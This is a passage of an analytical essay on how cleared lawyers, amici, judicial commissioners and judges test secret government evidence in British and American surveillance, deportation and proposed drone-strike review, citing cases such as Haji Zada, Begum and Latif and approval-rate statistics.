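The staff are a harder problem. Lord Mance was confident that any gap in the Chinese wall would quickly come to light, and he was partly right, because Toney noticed her papers had gone. But the emails about reporting her, and the Support Office's weak resistance, emerged only because a judge held a hearing about the visit. If the office had quietly talked her into giving up the files, probably nobody would have heard about it. The obvious remedy would be to move the office out of GLD. Chamberlain did not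 go that far, but he said the office needs people with the experience and temperament to stand up to the agencies, and that only staff working under it should collect an advocate's papers.

An advocate cannot have an absolute right to keep the papers. Some could put lives at risk if they leaked, and Chamberlain accepted that the government may need to move them when a building is no longer safe enough. He proposed controlling who handles them. At the end of a case, the Support Office should store or destroy the advocate's confidential notes and never let the opposing side have them. Papers from other cases also need protection, which would be easier if advocates could store each case's papers separately.

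The threat to Toney's clearance may have been the most serious part of the affair, even though no one appears to have carried it out. A special advocate who loses clearance loses all of this work, and other advocates will have read what MI6's lawyers were considering. Buley told the court that advocates might fear being punished for doing their job well, and he asked for guarantees. The judgment sets out how officials should collect papers but gives advocates no special protection against losing their clearance. The state has to be able to stop someone who leaks secrets, but it could require an agency to take a complaint about an opposing advocate to the judge first, and allow immediate suspension only in an emergency.

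Toney could protest because she was a senior figure in this field with a judge to turn to, and the 25 advocates could refuse appointments because they had other work. An intelligence officer assigned to check the colonel's file would have neither advantage. The officer's employer would control their clearance, computer login and promotion, and might be the organisation that wanted the strike.

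## Cleared outsiders in American secret courts

FISA Court judges choose the cleared outsiders, so an intelligence agency that dislikes an amicus cannot take its complaint to a minister. But the judges also decide whether they need an amicus, and in most cases they hear only from the government.

The court worked this way for decades before Congress created a panel of amici. In 2002 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA Court, met for the first time. Twelve senior government lawyers attended and nobody appeared for the other side, although the judges had accepted two written briefs from outsiders. Simon Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* quotes one judge's remark that someone reading the transcript might think the FISA Court was the government's opponent.

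Most members of Congress accepted one-sided hearings in 1978 because police apply for search warrants in much the same way, according to Patel and Koreh in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*. The comparison was never exact, because the target of an ordinary warrant gets notice and can challenge it later, whereas most FISA targets never learn about the order. It became much weaker when the court began to approve whole surveillance programmes. Under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects the messages of foreigners abroad without an order for each person, and inevitably collects some Americans' messages too. The court reviews the general rules for choosing targets and handling the data, but not the individual targets.

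### How an amicus joins a case

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 set out the procedure:

1. The presiding judges of the two courts pick at least five people who can serve. Candidates need relevant expertise, for example in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology, and must be eligible for a security clearance. They serve part-time.
2. When the government files an application, the judge considers whether it presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law".
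3. If it does, the judge must appoint an amicus, unless the judge finds that an appointment is "not appropriate".
4. In any other case, the judge may appoint an amicus but does not have to. The judge can choose a technical expert instead of a lawyer.

The test in the second step concerns the law, so the court can approve an application full of factual mistakes without an amicus if the legal question is routine. Chin points out that the Carter Page applications did not fall into the categories that Congress had expected to receive outside scrutiny. The colonel's case would probably not qualify either, because the doubts about it concern an informer and a phone.

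The exception in the third step gives judges a lot of freedom. In June 2015, Judge Dennis Saylor had to decide whether certain surveillance powers had survived a brief lapse in the law. He did not appoint an amicus because he thought the question had only one reasonable answer. He may have been right, but it is hard to be sure before hearing someone argue for a different one. Lord Phillips had a similar worry in *AF (No 3)* about judges who feel certain that nothing the suspect says could matter.

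Patel and Koreh identify three important matters in which they think the court should have had an amicus but did not. One was its 2017 approval of the rules for Section 702. The government had admitted that NSA analysts had been running prohibited searches on Americans, and Judge Rosemary Collyer complained of an institutional "lack of candor". She approved the programme after the NSA gave up the kind of collection that had caused much of the trouble. The court therefore obtained a significant change without an amicus, but it had to rely on the NSA, which had just misinformed it, to explain what had gone wrong.

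The Administrative Office of the US Courts publishes a yearly count of amicus appointments, and it recorded none for 2017. However, it also said that in three matters the court had told the government it was considering appointing an amicus, and the government had then dropped or changed its proposals. This suggests that the prospect of an amicus can have some effect that a count of appointments would miss, although the government may have had other reasons.

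### What an amicus may read and argue

An amicus can read the government's application, earlier legal rulings and any other material the judge considers relevant. The amicus can see classified documents only as far as is consistent with national security, and the government need not hand over legally privileged material. A British special advocate formally has a stronger right, covering all the relevant closed material, but neither can search an agency's records.

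The amicus assists the court and has no client. The law requires amici to provide, "as appropriate", arguments that advance privacy and civil liberties, technical information, or help with any other relevant matter. An amicus who thinks the government is right can therefore say so. A judge may trust the advice more because it does not always favour one side, but this freedom also means that in some cases nobody presents the best argument against the surveillance.

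The American secret courts have no rule like the British one on contact with the excluded party, because the target normally doesn't know the case exists. An amicus therefore can't get even the general account of a person's life that a special advocate can get before reading the closed file. If a man had sold his phone last year, for example, the court and its amicus would still think it was his.

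An amicus who loses cannot appeal. The government can appeal when the FISA Court refuses an application, but if the court grants one, the case goes further only if the judge sends a legal question to the Court of Review. The judge does this when review is needed to keep the law uniform or would serve the interests of justice. This is odd, because the judge who just rejected the amicus's argument decides whether a higher court should hear it.

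### The permanent advocate that Congress rejected

After the Snowden leaks, several members of Congress wanted a permanent special advocate at the FISA Court. The advocate would have routinely opposed the government, without waiting for a judge to decide that a case was novel. Congress rejected this proposal in 2015 in favour of the amicus panel.

Judge John Bates, a former presiding judge of the FISA Court, argued against adding an advocate in January 2014, in comments to Congress on behalf of the judiciary. He wrote that most applications depend on facts about a particular target, and that an advocate who could not speak to the target or investigate independently would be little help with those facts. He also feared that officials would tell the court less if they knew that an opponent would read what they disclosed.

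His first objection is good, and the British experience supports it. A special advocate cannot discover that the man in the café was paying his rent. But an advocate can still help test facts. Ahmad and Lewis identified the weak point in MI5's evidence about X within days, without any help from X. The second objection is less convincing. Officials must already tell the court the facts that hurt their case, and if they would hide those facts from a cleared critic, the court has a serious problem whether or not it appoints one.

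Lawyers also disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a public office with no injury of its own to bring an appeal, because American federal courts decide disputes between parties who have something at stake.

Chin revived the idea in 2021, proposing a permanent office that would act as a real adversary in the FISA Court and the Court of Review, and would also audit applications the judges had already approved. The audits would look for factual errors in ordinary cases without delaying them. Surveillance orders often come up for renewal, so an auditor who found a false statement could stop further monitoring, but an audit after a strike would come too late for anyone the strike had killed.

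### Whether the amici have made a difference

The amici are very hard to judge from the outside because most of their work is secret. Chin contacted all seven lawyers who had served on the panel and interviewed six of them. He also interviewed two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers, and read the declassified record.

He found that the amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence. This is useful evidence against one of the main objections to them. But judges appointed amici in only a small share of cases and could leave them out when time was short, so the finding is weaker evidence about what would happen if an outsider read every application.

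He was less favourable about the amici's influence, because the available record suggested that they had had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties. He examined how judges appointed them, what information they received and how they worked with the court's legal staff, and concluded that small improvements to the panel would not be enough.

Chin's study is unusually valuable because most of the panel's amici took part. But they described their own work anonymously, and readers cannot check their accounts against the classified files.

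Patel and Koreh instead analysed the decisions that the government had declassified in the first five years, and called the record "mixed at best". The judges had mostly rejected the amici's legal arguments in favour of the government's. They forced changes only when the evidence that an agency had broken the rules was overwhelming, and most of those changes were procedural and fairly modest. But the amici had made the judges address arguments about civil liberties, and the published opinions gave Congress and the press something to examine.

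Two quite different studies reached similar conclusions about the amici's influence, and neither found that amici had persuaded the court to impose serious limits on a major programme. A high rejection rate does not prove that the amici failed, because some of their arguments may have been wrong. The declassified opinions may also be unrepresentative.

### Two disputes over FBI searches

The FBI can search some of the messages that the NSA collects under Section 702, including by an American's name or email address. It does not need a warrant for the search, although it would usually need one to collect the American's messages directly. Amici challenged the rules for these searches twice, with different results.

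In 2015 the court appointed Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, as amicus. She argued that the FBI's rules went too far because they let agents search for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security. In her view, this was hard to reconcile with either the statute or the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed. He declined to treat each database search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and held that the programme as a whole was reasonable. But he did order the government to tell the court whenever agents searched for something other than foreign intelligence and then read an American's messages.

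By 2018 there was new evidence that the FBI had run large numbers of searches that broke its own rules. In one incident, against its lawyers' advice, it had searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computer systems. Congress had also passed a law requiring agencies to keep a record of each search term they used for an American, but the FBI proposed to log all its searches together without marking which ones concerned Americans.

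Jeffress returned as an amicus, with Jonathan Cedarbaum. They recommended that before agents read the messages found by a search for an American, they write down why they expected the search to produce relevant information. Judge James Boasberg held that the FBI's rules were inadequate under both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and he adopted the amici's recommendation as a remedy. The government appealed, but the Court of Review upheld his ruling on record-keeping in July 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

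The second case fits Patel and Koreh's pattern, because the amici could point to a long list of violations. Boasberg might have objected to the FBI's rules without the amici. Their clearest contribution was the practical remedy, which required agents to write only a sentence or two and gave later reviewers something to check. A similar requirement would add little work when using targeting software. An analyst could record the reason for trusting an informer before the approver saw the word "corroborated".

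### The 2024 changes

In 2020 the Senate voted overwhelmingly for a bill to strengthen the amicus system. The bill included some changes that Patel and Koreh supported, but it never became law. Congress made narrower changes in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act.

The Act requires the court to appoint an amicus when it reviews the government's Section 702 rules, even if the rules raise no novel question. The judge can still refuse after finding that an appointment is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay. As far as practicable, the amicus in these reviews should have expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection.

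The case for asking for both kinds of expertise is fairly strong, because someone who knows how collection works is more likely to notice when an official's description makes no technical sense. But people usually learn about secret collection by working for the government, so the rule may favour candidates who share the agencies' assumptions and exclude good privacy lawyers without that background. The exception for delay is harder to defend, because Chin found little evidence of harmful delay. During the 2024 debate, Senators Mike Lee and Peter Welch proposed an amendment to give amici a larger role, but the Senate voted it down.

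Another, less noticed part of the Act may matter more for testing evidence. When the government wants to monitor a particular American under the traditional part of FISA, the presiding judge must designate a lawyer to read the application. The lawyer gives the judge a written analysis of whether the evidence is sufficient and where it is weak, and recommends approving, refusing or changing the application. This review happens before the surveillance starts, even if the application raises no novel legal question.

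These lawyers cannot refuse an application, and they will not discover a fact that the FBI left out by reading it. They also work for the court, so they are closer to a careful assistant than to an opponent. But an assistant whose job is to find what is wrong with an application could help a good deal when the application is long and the judge has little time.

The FISA Court issued an opinion on search tools in March 2026, but it is unclear whether an amicus took part. If the opinion arose from a review of the Section 702 rules, the 2024 Act would have required the judge to appoint an amicus or find against appointing one. The Act had renewed Section 702 for only two years, to April 2026, so both sides had another chance to argue about amici. It is also unclear whether they secured any further change to the amicus rules.

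### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

The FISA Court normally decides whether the government may watch someone. Another American court can use secret evidence to expel a person from the country, and the law provides a cleared lawyer for some of those facing expulsion.

Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996. Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to deport foreign terrorists without revealing classified information, partly to protect intelligence from other countries. The Chief Justice assigns five federal trial judges to the court. All five current judges also sit on the FISA Court, according to Vladeck's *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*.

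No government used the court for 30 years. Andrew Arthur, a former immigration service lawyer, told CNN that ordinary immigration proceedings had protected secrets well enough in his time. He also expected any case in the court to reach the Supreme Court (Sneed (2026), in *Trump has activated a secretive court for deporting ‘alien terrorists’*).

The Attorney General begins a case with a secret application. A judge reads it without the other side present and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the person is an "alien terrorist" and that ordinary deportation proceedings would endanger national security. If so, the court holds a public hearing where the government must show that its allegation is more likely true than not. The judge cannot grant asylum. Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) adds that the Attorney General, not a court, would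 decide whether the person faced torture after deportation.

Under the U.S. Code's *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2023), the judge reads classified evidence in private, and the government must write an unclassified summary of it, similar to a British gist. The judge approves the summary only if it is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If the judge rejects it, the government has 15 days to revise it, and the case normally ends if the revision also fails.

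The judge can let the case continue without a summary after finding that the person's presence in the country and the summary itself would each probably cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury. A lawful permanent resident (green card holder) then gets a "special attorney" from a panel of cleared lawyers. A student or visitor instead gets a notice that no summary is possible, and the judge may still use the secret evidence.

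The special attorney reads the classified information on the resident's behalf and challenges its truth in a closed hearing. The attorney must not disclose the information to the resident or the resident's other lawyers. An attorney who does so faces a fine, 10 to 25 years in prison, or both.

| | FISA amicus | Removal court special attorney | British special advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The court | The judge, from a cleared panel | The Attorney General, usually after the excluded party nominates someone |
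| Whose side | Assists the court | Assists a permanent resident | Represents the excluded party's interests |
| What they read | The application and other papers the judge considers relevant | The classified information before the judge | All the relevant closed material, apart from redactions |
| Contact with the person affected | None in practice | May not disclose the classified information | Needs permission after reading the closed material |

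On its face, the American ban is narrower than the British one because it covers only the disclosure of classified information. A special attorney might therefore be able to ask the resident about a whole week in March without first asking a judge. But the attorney may choose not to, because a question that reveals too much could lead to at least ten years in prison.

Another problem is that a resident has a statutory right to a special attorney only after the summary has failed to win approval. An approved summary might be clear enough to answer and still misrepresent the evidence. The resident could deny meeting a bomb-maker, but only someone who had read the file could point out that the informer had never seen the resident before. British procedure is better here because the special advocate is involved before the judge settles the gist.

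Vladeck, a law professor, sees some advantages in the removal court. Its judges have lifetime appointments and experience with classified evidence, whereas ordinary immigration judges work for the Justice Department. A resident who loses without receiving a summary can also ask an appeals court to review the facts from scratch. He worries most that the government can win largely on evidence that the person never sees.

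### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

The Justice Department filed the court's first application on 15 July 2026, seeking to deport Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan woman and permanent resident who lived in Fort Worth, Texas. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty to charges connected with an Islamic State-inspired plan for a mass shooting on election day in 2024. The government had not charged her with any crime.

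Judge Joan Ericksen did not accept the first version of the application. After a hearing on 16 July, she wrote that the government could benefit from "more thoughtful consideration", because she had questions about how its allegations fitted the parts of the law it relied on. She raised these questions without prompting from an outsider, which was a good start for a new court.

The FBI arrested Haji Zada on 28 July, and she appeared in court in Washington two days later. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyer gave a terse unclassified summary that accused her of being an "alien terrorist". CBS News reports that Judge Ericksen pressed him for more detail. The lawyer also said that Haji Zada had formally pledged loyalty to Islamic State, according to Jewish World Review. Her public defender, Matthew Farley, called the procedure unconstitutional and asked the judge to dismiss the case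 and release her. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *The first case at a secretive US court* (2026) reports that Ericksen refused.

The next dispute was over whether Haji Zada's own lawyers could read the secret evidence. Ericksen had explained in a message to the public that a state-paid lawyer for a permanent resident must have a clearance high enough to review classified information. That requirement would make little sense if the lawyer could never see any. In American criminal trials, cleared defence lawyers often read classified evidence that they are not allowed to show their clients.

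The government refused to provide the evidence without a court order, according to Law & Crime, so Haji Zada's lawyers asked for one. They cited the statutory right to a "reasonable opportunity" to examine the evidence, and argued that a hearing on her release would be unfair if no cleared lawyer had read it. The argument was not certain to succeed, because the statute makes that right subject to its rules on classified information. If it failed, the lawyers would have to argue that she was not dangerous without knowing why the government thought she was.

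On 10 August Ericksen postponed the release hearing after the lawyers said they could not argue fairly for the detainee. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S* reports that Ericksen ordered the government to set out all the unclassified facts. The government had marked as confidential even the electronic documents it did provide, so the defence needed permission to quote them in public filings (Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Request for Public Filing* (2026)).

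Ericksen's *Order to Confer* (2026) set a new release hearing for 27 August, but she could not identify a federal agency with legal authority to supervise Haji Zada if released. It was also unclear whether the FBI could hold someone in a criminal jail for a civil case. Ericksen planned to hear the constitutional challenges separately, after both sides had submitted full arguments.

She never got to decide them. On 20 August she published an order postponing the release hearing at both sides' request. That day, the court also issued a sealed order for Haji Zada's removal, and the government deported her to Afghanistan on 26 August, according to JNS's *US Alien Terrorist Removal Court issues first deportation order in 30 years*. The public learned of this on 11 September, when the court unsealed the papers. Berger (2026), in *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan*,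 reports that Haji Zada had conceded she was an "alien terrorist". She also gave up her right to appeal.

The Justice Department called the outcome a victory for national security and the rule of law. Her lawyers said she had not accepted the court's legitimacy and that they had never received the evidence against her (444's *Egy afgán nő ügyében alkalmazták először az Egyesült Államok „idegen terroristák” kitoloncolására* (2026)). In late August, the court's list of public filings included a classified submission asking the judge to approve an unclassified summary, but no appointment of a special attorney. The part of the procedure designed to test secret evidence therefore seems not to have been used.

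The department said that Haji Zada had supported the plot, and JNS reports an allegation that she sold property to raise money for it. But The New Republic's *DOJ Ejects Green Card Holder Using Alien Terrorist Removal Court* says investigators had noted that she did not know about the men's plans. The classified evidence may have resolved this contradiction, and a cleared lawyer could have checked whether it did.

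Her concession is weak evidence that the secret file was accurate, because nobody outside the case knows why she gave up. She may have thought the allegation was true, or preferred Afghanistan to months in an American jail while her lawyers fought over a file they could not read. British claimants who settle during a closed material procedure face a similar choice.

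## Who can refuse after reading secret evidence

Special advocates and amici argue, but a judge decides. Someone designing a check on automated force might therefore prefer to copy an official who reads the evidence before the state acts and whose permission the state needs. Britain and the United States both have such officials for surveillance. They seldom refuse outright, and it is hard to tell whether that is because they are too trusting or because the agencies bring them good applications.

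### The double lock

A British intelligence agency that wants to tap a phone needs a warrant from a minister, usually the Home Secretary or the Foreign Secretary. The minister's signature used to be enough, but the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 added a second approval by a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. This "double lock" also covers equipment interference, the Act's term for hacking phones and computers. When the police want to hack a device, a chief constable usually issues the warrant instead of a minister.

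The procedure has four steps:

1. The agency writes an application explaining what it wants to do, to whom and why.
2. The minister decides whether the warrant is necessary, for example to protect national security, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to gain.
3. A Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on both points and can ask for more information first.
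4. If the commissioner refuses, the minister receives written reasons and can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the group, to decide instead. The Act provides no appeal from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's own refusal.

Nobody in this process argues for the target, so the commissioner has to think of the objections alone.

In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first. A commissioner then has until the end of the third working day after that to approve or refuse it. A refusal ends the warrant, and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can also order it to destroy what it has collected, but whatever it did before the refusal remains lawful. This is tolerable for a phone tap because the agency can delete a recording, but under a similar rule for strikes, the refusal could come days after the target had been killed.

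The Act tells commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review. Judges traditionally ask whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one. That could have made the second lock very weak, since a minister can be reasonable and still wrong. But IPCO (2018) said in an advisory notice that commissioners would not just ask whether the minister had been irrational, because that would not be an independent safeguard. Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants* reported that the notice gave commissioners more room to challenge ministers than many commentators had expected.

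Even a demanding commissioner depends on the agency for the facts. In 2019 Sir Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, found that he could not reconcile MI5's assurances about its handling of intercepted data with what MI5 had known for years. The commissioners had relied on those assurances when approving warrants.

A veto gives the person reading secret evidence some leverage, because a commissioner can refuse a warrant until the agency answers a question, while an inspector usually has to complain and wait. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to certain Foreign Office assessments, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). It was the first time a public authority had refused the Commissioner documents. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the assessments in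 September 2024.

Like the special advocates, the commissioners are vulnerable because the government pays for their support. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants they check, gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO has recently reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work.

### How often the commissioners refuse

IPCO reports that commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024: one of 3,059 for interception, eight of 3,036 for hacking, one for a warrant covering a class of large personal datasets, and three to keep legally privileged material. In 93 cases they asked for more information, and most of those applicants won approval after supplying enough information or revising the application.

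IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes a similarly small number of refusals for 2023. But a few refusals can matter if they concern a particular type of warrant. In 2019 the commissioners refused several police applications for "thematic" hacking warrants, each of which can cover a group of people or devices.

In 2024, about 9% of interception warrants and 19% of hacking warrants were urgent, so the agency could start before a commissioner had looked at them. Ministers also granted 436 warrants for interference with property and 92 for acts abroad under an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which is outside the double lock, so no commissioner had to approve them. The warrants for acts abroad can protect officers from liability in Britain for conduct that would otherwise be a crime. British commissioners therefore have no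 veto in some of the cases most like the use of force.

### The FISA Court's two approval rates

An American judge has more freedom than a Judicial Commissioner on the main question, because under traditional FISA the judge must personally find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent before surveillance can begin. The judge defers to a senior official's certification that the surveillance is meant to collect foreign intelligence, and if the target is an American, can reject it only if it is "clearly erroneous". In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days.

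The court's approval rate depends on which version of an application one counts. Its rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least a week before it wants a decision, and the government can amend it in response to the court's questions before filing the final version. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports both counts for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and changed the orders in only eight. But the court's administrators, who count proposed applications, recorded 257 for surveillance or physical searches. Judges granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. This count includes proposals that the government withdrew after the court indicated it would not grant them.

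| Applications | Number | Refused | Changed or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK interception warrants, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 | Not published separately |
| UK hacking warrants, 2024 | 3,036 | 8 | Not published separately |
| FISA Court, final applications for electronic surveillance, 2025 | 250 | 0 | 8 |
| FISA Court, proposed applications for surveillance or searches, 2025 | 257 | 3 | 97, including 15 partial denials |

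The court approved 100% of applications by one count and 61% by another. Both figures are correct, but the second is more informative because it includes the stage at which judges do most of their work.

James Boasberg, the former presiding judge whose ruling on FBI searches the Court of Review upheld, defended the FISA court at a conference in March 2026. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports him saying that judges require changes to about one application in five. He said they ask, for example, how the government knows that the target rather than his wife will use a computer, or that a contact was not innocent. The colonel would want to ask very similar questions about the phone and the informer.

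The figures do not show how much the judges change. A modification might protect the target's wife from surveillance or correct a date. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must state how many orders judges modify and deny, but need not state how large the changes are or why the judges made them.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

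Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former senior Justice Department lawyer, disputes the common criticism that a low refusal rate proves a court is a rubber stamp. In his view, the FISA Court may have a powerful effect on which applications the government brings (Goldsmith (2013), in *Neal Katyal on a Drone “National Security Court” Within the Executive Branch*). An agency that expects hard questions will drop its weak cases or improve them.

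Both explanations can produce the same refusal rate. Suppose an agency's staff draft 1,000 applications, 100 of them too weak to approve. The agency's lawyers throw out 95 of the weak ones, and a careful judge refuses four of the remaining five. The judge has refused 4 of 905 applications, or about 0.4%. At a second agency, the lawyers throw out nothing, and a careless judge refuses only four of the 100 weak applications. That judge has refused 4 of 1,000, also 0.4%, but has approved 96 weak applications, compared with one for the careful judge.

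An auditor could tell the two agencies apart by examining applications that the judge approved. In a random sample of 100, the auditor would probably find no bad applications from the first agency and nine or ten from the second. The auditor would need to search the agency's own records, which Horowitz did not do in his audit of FISA applications.

Several other kinds of data would help:

- **Drafts and final versions.** Comparing them would show whether the judges' questions had changed anything important.
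- **Second opinions.** Two judges could decide the same application separately, and frequent disagreement would suggest that approval depends on who happens to be on duty.
- **Planted errors.** An inspector could insert a test application with a serious flaw, much as airports test their screeners with fake weapons.

IPCO already publishes something close to the first of these for communications data, which is mostly records of who contacted whom and when. Its staff, not judges, decide most of these applications. In 2024 they rejected 65 out of 320,539 and returned 29,129, about 9%, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. These figures are fairly good evidence that somebody reads the applications. The same breakdown would be useful for warrants, which are far more intrusive.

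The FISA Court's figures also make it hard to believe that the court simply rubber-stamps every application. But the judges in Carter Page's case could not have learned about the CIA's memo however carefully they read the applications.

### Reading everything without deciding afresh

A judge may have full access to a secret file and the power to reject the government's case, but still not be free to follow their own view of the evidence. They may have to give weight to somebody else's judgement, which is called deference. British and American courts have applied deference quite differently.

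Shamima Begum left London for Syria in 2015, aged 15, and joined Islamic State. In 2019 the Home Secretary took away her British citizenship on national security grounds. She appealed to SIAC, the tribunal that Parliament created after *Chahal*, and asked to return to Britain so that she could take part properly in the appeal. The Court of Appeal ruled she should be allowed to return, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Begum* (2021).

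Lord Reed criticised the Court of Appeal for assessing the risk itself. Parliament had given that task to the Home Secretary, who answers to Parliament for it, and judges have neither the same expertise nor the same accountability. He said that in such an appeal SIAC must decide for itself whether the decision breaches human rights law or would make the person stateless. But on whether the person is a threat, it mainly asks whether the Home Secretary made a legal error, ignored something relevant, or reached a view that no reasonable minister could hold.

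In February 2023, after reading open and closed evidence, SIAC found a credible suspicion that Begum had been trafficked to Syria for sexual exploitation. It still dismissed her appeal, because it was largely for the Home Secretary to decide how much weight to give that possibility. A special advocate may therefore lose before SIAC even after persuading the judges that the government has probably exaggerated a threat.

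This deference is defensible because an intelligence service sees many files and may recognise a pattern that a judge with one file would miss, and because voters can remove a minister who gets it wrong. The argument is weaker when the dispute is about a past event, such as whether a man was in a café on 12 March. Judges decide such questions all the time, and the answers don't depend on political judgement.

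*Latif v Obama* (2011) was about a past event. Adnan Latif, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo, challenged his detention. The government relied mainly on an intelligence report that said he had admitted training with the Taliban when interviewed soon after his capture in late 2001. Latif said that he had travelled to get treatment for an old head injury and that the report had garbled his words. The trial judge did not find the report reliable enough and ordered Latif's release.

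The federal appeals court in Washington overturned that order by two votes to one. The majority held that judges must apply a "presumption of regularity" to official records, including intelligence reports. A judge must assume that the official accurately recorded what the person said, unless the other side produces enough evidence to the contrary, but need not assume that the person was telling the truth.

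Latif's main complaint was that the officials had misreported him, so the presumption helped the government on the very point in dispute, even though this distinction is sensible in theory. Judge David Tatel, who dissented, thought the presumption suitable for routine records made by a process that courts understand. Officials had produced this report in the confusion of a war, by a process the court knew very little about. The appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Latif died at Guantánamo in September 2012.

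In the colonel's case, the American presumption would favour the translation of the intercepted calls and the agency's note of what the informer had said, but it would leave open whether the informer had lied. The British approach would go further in one respect, because a reviewer might accept the agency's overall view that the man was dangerous if a reasonable official could hold it. Either rule could let a mistake through even when the reviewer thought there probably was one.

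### A court to approve killings

Some American politicians have wanted judges to read the evidence before a strike. In September 2011 a US drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government considered an al-Qaeda leader, without a judge's approval. In February 2013 the press obtained a Justice Department paper that defended killing such citizens, and that same week the Senate's intelligence committee questioned John Brennan, the nominee to run the CIA.

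In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of John O. Brennan to Be Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said she intended to study a proposal for an "analogue" of the FISA Court to review drone strikes, but she did not endorse it. Roll Call's *After a Decade of Drone Strikes, Lawmakers Ponder Judicial Oversight* (2013) reports that Senator Angus King asked her to consider an outside judicial process for US citizens who were senior al-Qaeda leaders. In the House, Adam Schiff was working on his own version, which might have placed the review before or after a strike.

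Jeh Johnson had advised on such operations as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, a post he had recently left. In *A "Drone Court"*, a speech in New York, Johnson (2013) accepted that independent judges would add credibility, but he described himself as a sceptic for three main reasons.

Johnson's first objection was speed. Under the policy of the time, the government could deliberately kill a citizen only if that person was a senior operational leader who posed an imminent threat and could not feasibly be captured. Johnson had seen the assessment of whether capture was feasible change several times in one night. If officials had to return to a judge after each change, they might miss the target or, worse, stop reconsidering.

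He also doubted that judges were competent to make these decisions, because they usually work from settled facts, while the facts behind a targeting decision keep changing. If a court had to approve every strike away from a conventional battlefield, its judges would need offices in the Pentagon, secure communications at all hours and time to question intelligence officers. Johnson thought they could not decide properly "on the papers", which is how an approver like the colonel normally decides.

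His third objection concerned the constitutional role of judges. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and Johnson argued that Congress could not hand part of that power to a court. Federal courts also exist to decide disputes between parties, and here only one party would appear. Search warrants give the FISA Court a precedent for one-sided hearings, but judges have no comparable tradition of authorising the killing of an enemy.

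Johnson also warned that if the extra procedure applied only when officials knew a target was American, they would have a reason not to find out who was at a training camp or driving a truck.

### Reviewing the list before the strike

The best reply to the point about speed came from Robert Chesney, a law professor who testified to the House Judiciary Committee that February. Chesney (2013), in *Written Statement of Professor Robert Chesney*, separated two decisions that people often treat as one. Officials first decide whether a known person belongs to the category of people they may attack. Later, when intelligence suggests that they have found that person, they must decide whether the identification is correct and whether to strike there and then. He proposed that a judge review only the first decision.

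Stage one is usually slow. Press accounts described several agencies debating a name before it reached the president. Goldsmith notes that adding someone to a target list could take weeks or months, and that FISA judges often act very quickly when they have to. Chesney would still have set strict time limits and allowed an exception for emergencies.

Johnson partly agreed. He thought the only question officials could plausibly refer to a court was whether someone was a senior al-Qaeda leader plotting to kill Americans. He doubted that it was worth creating a court for that question alone, since the government had to ask whether every target, American or not, was a member of the enemy.

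As evidence of judges' competence, Chesney pointed to the Guantánamo cases, in which judges regularly decided whether a detainee belonged to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. They had mostly required the government to show that its claim was more likely true than not. Chesney thought that this standard might be too demanding before a strike, but that requiring only "some evidence" might be too weak. He expected judges to disagree with the government rarely, but often enough to make the review worthwhile. This may be too hopeful, because he relied on the independence of the Guantánamo trial judges, and in *Latif* an appeals court had already overruled one of them for being too sceptical of an intelligence report.

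Johnson would answer the constitutional objection by limiting the court to American citizens and permanent residents, whose constitutional rights would then weigh against the president's war powers. He estimated that a court for citizens alone might hear less than one case a year. But he also expected other countries to ask why their citizens deserved less, and the only good answer to that is a legal one. The man in the colonel's case would get no review unless he were an American citizen or permanent resident.

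Stephen Vladeck, who later wrote about the removal court, thought a killing court had deeper problems. In *Why a "Drone Court" Won't Work* (2013), he argued that search warrants and FISA orders are constitutional partly because someone may be able to contest them later. Chesney agreed that this was a "razor-thin legal fiction" for the FISA Court, and concluded that a killing court would not necessarily be much worse. Vladeck thought the difference mattered because the whole purpose of approving a strike in advance would be to avoid a later case.

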